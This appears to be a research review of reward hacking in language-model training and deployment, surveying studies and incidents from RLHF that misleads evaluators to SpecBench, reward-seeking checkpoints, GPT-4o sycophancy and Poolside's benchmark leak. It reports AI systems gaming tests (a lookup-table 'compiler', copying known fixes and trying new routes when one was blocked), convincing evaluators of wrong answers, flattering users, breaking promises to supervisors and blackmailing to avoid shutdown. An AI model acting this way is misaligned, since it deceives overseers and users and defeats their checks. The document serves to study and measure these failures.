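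Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 percent, but its clear structure let evaluators find the mistake. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluation errors.

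This problem is harder than the decline in summary quality, which people could see for themselves. Here the flawed proxy is people's judgement, as it was with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, so the reward and the approval rate can rise together. Developers usually catch a bad proxy by reading some outputs, but they can make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues detected the failure only because they had an answer key.

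They also trained models directly on correctness and tested them on 160 of the original 250 questions per task. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward good explanations, and many evaluators chose "not sure". A developer who chose a training method by its gain in approval would have favoured the one that did not improve correctness.

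### A reward model without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage. The policy saw only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its answers were correct, so the main thing training could improve was the plausibility of the arguments.

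Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

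They don't count this last run as reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is still a weak Goodhart effect. The large difference between the two runs comes from access to the passage. The policy and the reward model gained that access together, so the experiment can't show how much each one's access contributed.

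A version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, although it presented its setup as standard practice.

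The critique does not overturn the finding that real evaluators accepted more wrong answers. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, at least on the reading questions. It weakens the programming result less. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback (a sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025 is a well-known case).

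### Training on cases like the test

Behaviour such as restraint under pressure has no answer key, so developers test for it with invented scenarios. In one set of tests from the AI company Anthropic, a model acts as an agent with a goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this unethical behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model, then checked the results with a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

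Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate sample transcripts rather than to maximise a reward. The test score can still act as a proxy, because developers keep the training data that improves it. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
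|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers produced transcripts with reasons by telling Claude to think about its values when it wrote the responses. They deleted that instruction before training. The advice data were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to suggest what to do.

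The audit showed differences between training approaches that the tests could not. Training on test-like scenarios removed failed tests as a sign of a broader problem but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

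A released model showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Training on material about principles also helped on tests that did not resemble the material. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

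It is less clear that the reasons made the advice data carry over. Adding reasons to test-like scenarios lowered misbehaviour from 15 to 3 percent, but this was measured on the tests, not the audit. The advice data also differed from those scenarios in subject and format, and Claude had revised every answer to fit the constitution. Without that revision, misbehaviour on the tests was 19 percent instead of 1, so the subject alone had little effect.

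### Legal answers without a verdict

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using a deliberately crude proxy reward, which they tracked throughout training. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right.

All three features increased on 320 test questions. The average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and legal terms rose from 0.09 to 1.08. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. Sahoo and Shenk also checked accuracy during training on 84 held-out questions, where it had already fallen from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476. That sample is small, so the drop amounts to only 14 questions.

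Most of the fall to 7.2 percent came from missing answers, not worse legal reasoning. The model had to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 by the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, or it may have reached the token limit before answering. Sahoo and Shenk say a test with a higher limit would distinguish these explanations.

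Too few usable answers remained to show whether the model's legal reasoning changed. On the larger set, accuracy among usable answers rose from 56 to 66 percent, but only about 35 responses had a usable answer. On the smaller set, it fell from 54 to 20 percent, or one right answer out of five. The experiment used only one model and one random seed. It shows how badly a reward based on appearance can fail, but not how often failures of this size happen with more sensible rewards.

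### Reading two measures together

All these experiments pair the optimised score with a measure not used in training. Plotting both at many stages is most informative, because comparing only the start and the end can show that the score rose without a real gain, but not whether performance peaked in between. Wen and colleagues' main results compare only the start and the end, while Stiennon and colleagues' series of policies shows performance rising and then falling.

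The choice of second measure also matters. During training, Sahoo and Shenk recorded a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, 50 percent of responses to the 320 questions were right and 40 percent were wrong, an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2 percent were right and 3.7 percent were wrong, an average of about 0.035. The average looks almost flat, even though the model had nearly stopped giving right answers. Another of their diagnostics rated how lawyerly a response looked, but it depended mainly on length, which the proxy already rewarded, so it rose with the proxy and did not reveal the problem.

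Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used a better pair of reward and separate test. An AI judge provided the only reward for solving mathematics problems, and a hidden program checked the answers every ten training steps. The program agreed with a blind manual review on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. The study counted exploitation only if the share of answers that matched a known flaw, fooled the judge and failed the hidden check rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

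By this standard, policies exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. The algorithm scores each response relative to others for the same problem, so a wrong answer that gets credit has more influence when few of the others are right. These rates are weak evidence of how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training, because Lyu and colleagues had put examples of the flawed answers into the policy's earlier training. No exploitation occurred in three runs without those examples.

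They could also predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first flaw in only six, so an audit of the judge needs to include the policy as well.

A second measure with its own errors gives less certain results. Suppose that a share c of answers is correct, and that evaluators accept a share h of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones. Then

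approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f

In an invented example with error rates similar to those on Wen and colleagues' reading questions, half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and evaluators accept 70 percent of the correct ones each time. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40 to 65 percent, approval rises from 55 to 67.5 percent with no gain in correctness. A developer relying on error rates measured before training would wrongly conclude that correctness had risen from 50 to about 92 percent. The developer needs to measure the error rates again on the trained model's answers, which requires some answers whose correctness is known.

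Replacing people with a stronger AI judge does not remove this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small AI judges and used a much larger model as the gold judge. With judges that scored answers immediately, the training score rose and the gold score eventually fell, as in the earlier gold-model experiments. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned a formula for deceiving the judges instead of doing what users asked. The same formula worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, in a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model.

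When both measures rise, the outputs may be better, or they may exploit an error that both share. A third measure helps only if its errors differ from those of the first two, and three AI judges may share many errors.

An audit also leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes one of the company's automated audits as only a proxy for real-world misalignment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of failure in frontier models beyond those in the earlier blackmail tests, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

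Even a good second measure can lose its independence if developers use it to choose what to keep. Kutasov and colleagues describe revising their methods until the improvements carry over to a held-out test. This is sensible, but a developer who tries many training datasets and keeps the one with the best held-out result is selecting on that result, much as best-of-n sampling selects on a reward. The more datasets the developer tries, the more likely it is that the chosen one scored highest partly because of errors in the test. Checking the final choice then requires a test that played no part in choosing it.

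## Experiments with longer search and more capable models

A developer whose system scores well without doing the work might try to fix the problem by letting the same model search for longer, which makes the optimiser stronger, or by switching to a more capable model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on programming tasks and checked the results with tests that played no part in the search.

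### Visible and hidden tests

SpecBench contains 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions run from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. For each task, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests. It runs the visible tests, revises its program and repeats. Each task also has hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

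Each visible test covers a single feature. In a database task, for example, separate tests check whether the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all of these in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that follows the specification should pass both the visible and the hidden tests. The specification requires every combination of features that the hidden tests use, and it includes a warning to the agent that people will use the features together. Each task also has a reference solution that passes every test, so it is possible to pass the hidden tests without failing the visible ones.

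An outer search program ran the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code it should work on next. The Linear method always continued from the latest version. Autoresearch also followed a single line of revisions but kept the version with the highest visible score. AIDE explored several branches and extended the highest-scoring one. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any effect of extra steps came from search alone.

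### Large gaps behind high scores

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, whichever search method it used. Hidden scores were lower and varied much more. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points under all three methods. No method was consistently the safest. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

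Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The number of visible tests averaged 53 on tasks under 10,000 lines and 54 on tasks over 25,000 lines, although the reference solutions for the larger tasks were about nine times as long. The trend could therefore be due to less thorough testing as much as to longer tasks.

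### What longer search changed

Longer search did not reliably shrink the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code, it started smaller and grew in later steps, and the most severe gaps often grew too. The typical gap stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch.

A likely reason is that the visible score stops being a useful guide once a program passes nearly every visible test. Two programs that score 100 percent rank equally in the search, even if only one can combine features. Further steps can then improve or damage the program without changing its score.

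The gap between visible and hidden pass rates can grow even as a program improves. If the visible rate rises from 60 to 100 percent and the hidden rate from 55 to 70, the gap grows from 5 to 30 points. The growing gaps in SpecBench therefore show that search failed to bring the two scores together, but not that it lowered true performance.

In one run, though, true performance clearly fell. Codex was writing a C compiler, and at one step it produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. At a later step, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new "compiler" recognised each of these programs and returned the stored output, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it for its higher visible score,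 so the search ended with a worse compiler than it had found earlier.

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the gap between visible score and real improvement can widen with search. Three models spent 100 steps trying to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was each program's speed on its own, and a separate test measured how fast a full AI model trained with the new program in place. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some programs that showed no improvement in the separate test may have been genuinely faster but made no practical difference to training. If a program takes up 1 percent of training time, doubling its speed saves half a percent of the total, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

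### Gaming or unfinished work

Under SpecBench's definition, any positive gap is reward hacking, but Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but didn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Its grouping code, for instance, couldn't find columns that its joining code had added.

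An honest but imperfect programmer would leave a gap too. Suppose that each feature works 95 percent of the time and that failures are independent. A test of one feature then passes 95 percent of the time, a test of four features 81 percent (0.95⁴), and a test of ten features 60 percent. The pass rates for four and ten features are 14 and 35 points below the rate for one, even without any optimisation against the visible tests.

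Zhao and colleagues checked whether agents merely lacked a reason to combine features by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could already do the work but had received no signal to do it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the agents lacked the skill to make the features work together.

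Human supervision didn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a separate C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The project had relied on a large test suite that checks only valid programs. The gap of 14.5 points is much smaller than the median of 55 for autonomous agents that used AIDE on the same task. But about half of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite that had guided the compiler's development, so the comparison makes the compiler look better than it should.

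A small gap doesn't prove that a program is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The hidden pass rate is a better measure of the work. Knowing whether a gap comes from gaming or from unfinished work is mainly useful for predicting what a more capable model will do, since such a model can finish more of the work but can also find more exploits.

### More capable models

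In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps. Visible scores were almost the same for all models, but stronger models passed more of the hidden tests. Even the strongest still had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models also came from different developers and had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate capability. (Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found nearly equal gaps for two sizes of policy.)

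Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, where they trained models on a flawed reward. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the researchers had planted three flaws in the testing software. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They measured true performance with a complete set of tests that they never used in training.

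Beigi and colleagues counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and under 10 percent on the complete ones. By the end of training, exploits made up 8 percent of the output of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion.

More training also made matters worse. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. The model also became better at recognising exploits. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82 percent of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14 percent as correct and identified 74 percent as wrong. This did not reduce exploitation, because the reward still favoured exploits. The planted flaws may have been easier to find than real ones,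 so these percentages don't estimate how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished models in eight settings, three of which involved coding. In one setting, a model must summarise an article, but the task file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the answer. The model exploits this if it invents a summary without reporting the problem. In another, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the programming problems, one of the tests accepts only a wrong answer.

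One comparison used four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had produced one model from the other with reinforcement learning for reasoning, using rewards that included automatic checks of mathematics and code. The model with the extra training exploited the settings more often in every pair, from 1.32 to 2.7 times as often. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others.

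Greater skill explains part of the increase, since some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. The pair with the smallest increase is a less clean comparison, because its starting model had already learned from other reasoning models' outputs and its developers combined reinforcement learning with DPO. The training stage applied more optimisation and also produced a more capable model, so these results can't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of capability.

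Raising a model's reasoning budget leaves its weights unchanged, so it comes closer to testing the effect of search alone. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the budget from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six models they tested exploited the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

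The effect also varied by task. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. The Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall rates of exploiting flaws with no reasoning. Extra reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it can also lead it to reconsider using it.

### Later checkpoints and the grader

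Counting exploits doesn't reveal whether a model is responding to the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to help users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They studied four checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. For each comparison, they

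1. wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, which claimed that the grader rewards one behaviour and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite,
2. trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, and
3. gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents had to give users and the grader opposing preferences, because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. They described only what each party wanted, so a copy couldn't imitate an AI system from them.

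Højmark and colleagues began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly on average. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention the grader, so a general increase in responsiveness to such documents does not fully explain the trend.

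The effect also appeared in an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The supposed preference changed the early checkpoint's behaviour by 16 points and the late checkpoint's by 78. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded, so a developer who tested only under those conditions would have thought training had improved the model.

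Training that rewarded cheating on unit tests also increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style. The shift rose from 33 to 86 points in the model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on some programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

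### How capability can both reduce and increase gaming

In SpecBench, a good enough program earns full marks honestly, so a sufficiently skilled model doesn't need an exploit. Other tasks are impossible to complete honestly, such as summarising an empty file or making a valid sale to a customer who doesn't exist. Only an exploit can earn the top score on these tasks, and more capable models are better at finding it. Højmark and colleagues likewise created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what everyone else wants.

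A model could earn full marks on Beigi and colleagues' flawed tests by solving the problems honestly, but the problems were hard. The 14-billion-parameter model never averaged more than 49 percent on the complete tests. An exploit could pass the flawed tests without solving the problem, and reinforcement learning made whatever scored best more common. SpecBench's agents received no reinforcement learning during the search, so a successful exploit in one task did not make exploits more likely in the next.

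The studies also measure different things. Unfinished work accounts for most of SpecBench's gap, so the gap can shrink while gaming increases. In a hypothetical example, one model cheats in 2 percent of its runs, with a gap of 100 points each time, and unfinished work leaves an average gap of 40 points in the rest. A more capable model cheats in 6 percent of its runs, with the same 100-point gap, but has an average gap of only 20 points in the rest. The overall average gap falls from about 41 points to about 25, which would look like a large improvement on the benchmark even though the rate of cheating has tripled.

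Models that can find an exploit don't always use it, so a developer can't infer from a model's capability how often it will exploit a flawed score. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Beigi and colleagues compared, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 was the best at recognising the flaws, but it exploited them less often than the other instruction-tuned models. In the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Grok 4 had the highest rate of exploitation and the Claude models the lowest, although all were leading models of their time.

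Searching longer with the same model adds no information about requirements the score doesn't measure, so it improves the work only while higher scores still come from better work. A more capable model can sometimes infer those requirements from the specification, which is probably why stronger models passed more of SpecBench's hidden tests.

### Optimising prompts

Developers can also optimise the instructions they give a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt and kept the versions that scored better. In one system, a model had to find contract clauses that broke company policy and explain the problem. An AI judge then compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimising model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge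 scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but precision in finding defects did not change.

The size of this jump is uncertain. Each test set with this kind of score had fewer than 20 cases, and no single number of cases below 20 can produce both 23.1 and 80.0 percent, so the figures must either combine several test sets or come from different numbers of cases. Wahi also ran each test only once, used a single family of models, and worked on internal systems that outsiders can't examine. Still, the incident shows how a score can more than triple without a change in the model's weights or in its ability to find defects.

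Prompt optimisation can exploit much cruder faults. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimising model replaced an AI judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the broken prompt and kept it until a person noticed.

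Optimisation can also remove abilities a prompt already had. A software fault had labelled some defective contracts as compliant, so the reviewing model lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. In response, the optimising model deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the reviews worse. The same happens in a strong Goodhart effect, but here the cause was wrong labels rather than a gap in the test's coverage.

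Prompts can only steer what a model already does, but whether this makes them safer to optimise than weights depends on which outputs the score overrates. In the earlier five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the score overrates the most common output, and a limited, prompt-like adjustment lowered the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. With a different score that overrated only rare outputs, the same kind of adjustment raised the average to 0.60, while best-of-n sampling with thousands of samples lowered it to about 0.10.

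## Reports from deployed systems and audits of benchmark scores

OpenAI has described two cases in which reward signals changed ChatGPT's behaviour in ways the company did not want. Researchers designed most of the experiments above to catch such failures. In these two cases, people noticed the problem in models already in everyday use, before any test detected it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

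According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

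An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer earns 3 points from the primary signal and none from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 2 from the primary signal and 1 from user ratings. If user ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the frank answer wins 3 to 2.5. If they count twice as much, the flattering answer wins 4 to 3. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

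Before the release, offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. But the new reward signal also came from user ratings, so an answer that pleased people by flattering them could score well in both training and the A/B test. The offline evaluations might have provided an independent check, but none measured sycophancy.

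Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

A thumbs-up also records only what a user thinks of one answer at the time. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If ChatGPT encourages a rash decision, the user can click thumbs-up long before learning how it turns out.

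OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and concluded from early use, including user feedback, that its behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday to limit the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

This is good evidence that a reward can cause harm in a product, because OpenAI changed the rewards and the model then changed in the direction the new signal would favour. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI said only that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Restoring the old version reversed every change together, so it could not show which one was responsible. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy at successive stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved before it got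 worse.

### The goblin habit

The second case was much less serious, but OpenAI traced it further. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained about overfamiliar answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase.

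A personality called "Nerdy", one of several that users could select, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the personality's reward signal tended to score outputs with these words higher. That percentage does not show how much higher the scores were. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the word itself earned the extra reward. Reinforcement learning would still make the word more common,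 because it does so for every feature of a high-scoring output, including features that contributed nothing to the score.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from outputs with the instructions to outputs without them. The habit could also spread through later training, because the company reused model outputs as examples. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

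OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes did not solve the problem immediately, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

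This is stronger evidence about the cause than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI could check how the reward scored particular outputs. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI did not report that answers had become less accurate or useful, and it called a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming. "Goblin" is an unusual word, easy to notice and count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident phrasing, that phrasing could spread in the same way and be much harder to find.

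### Poolside's weekend jump

A score can also rise because a model has found the answers to the test. Many coding benchmarks are open to this because of how designers build them. For SWE-bench and its successors, designers take a bug or missing feature that programmers have already dealt with in a public software project, and restore the code to its earlier state. An AI agent then has to make the change, and hidden tests check the result. The programmers' original fix, which serves as the reference solution, usually remains on the web and sometimes in the files the agent receives.

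*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, its Laguna M.1 model gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. The model's score of about 64 percent would have topped the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. They found that the files for each task contained the project's later history, including the fix, and that the agent had learned to look there.

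When the team removed that history, agents looked for the solution first on GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, and then in web archives and collections of published software. Poolside tried blocking GitHub, which helped on the SWE-bench family but interfered with installing software that the tasks needed. Agents also had legitimate reasons to consult the site. In some cases the team could not decide whether an agent had cheated. On one graphics task, for example, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it.

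Poolside's training reward was the same whether an agent copied a working fix or wrote its own. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the only positive reward was 1 point for code that passed the project's own tests, and code that failed earned 0. Many of the training tasks came from changes to public projects. If the fixes were available in those tasks too, reinforcement learning would have made copying more common, and this is probably how the agent learned to do it. But Poolside did not report how often the agent copied fixes during training, so this explanation is an inference from the benchmark score.

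The version of Laguna M.1 that Poolside later released scores 49.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. The 15-point difference from the suspicious run does not measure the effect of copying, because the two scores come from different versions of the model. Poolside removed the leaked history from all affected benchmarks before computing its final scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says an AI judge and a manual review then found no significant cheating.

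Other developers have seen such copying in training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in both training and evaluation, models retrieved fixes from project histories or copied the missing code from another copy of the project on the same machine. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment on uncleaned tasks that counted telltale keywords to track attempts to look up fixes. The count includes failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much reward the model gained this way. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked one route during monitored training, agents tried others.

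### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, measured how much such look-ups affect the scores of finished models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports that an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort. The auditor was not told which attempts had passed. It judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web.

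Cursor then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and almost all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, the largest drop in the study. The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than 1 percentage point.

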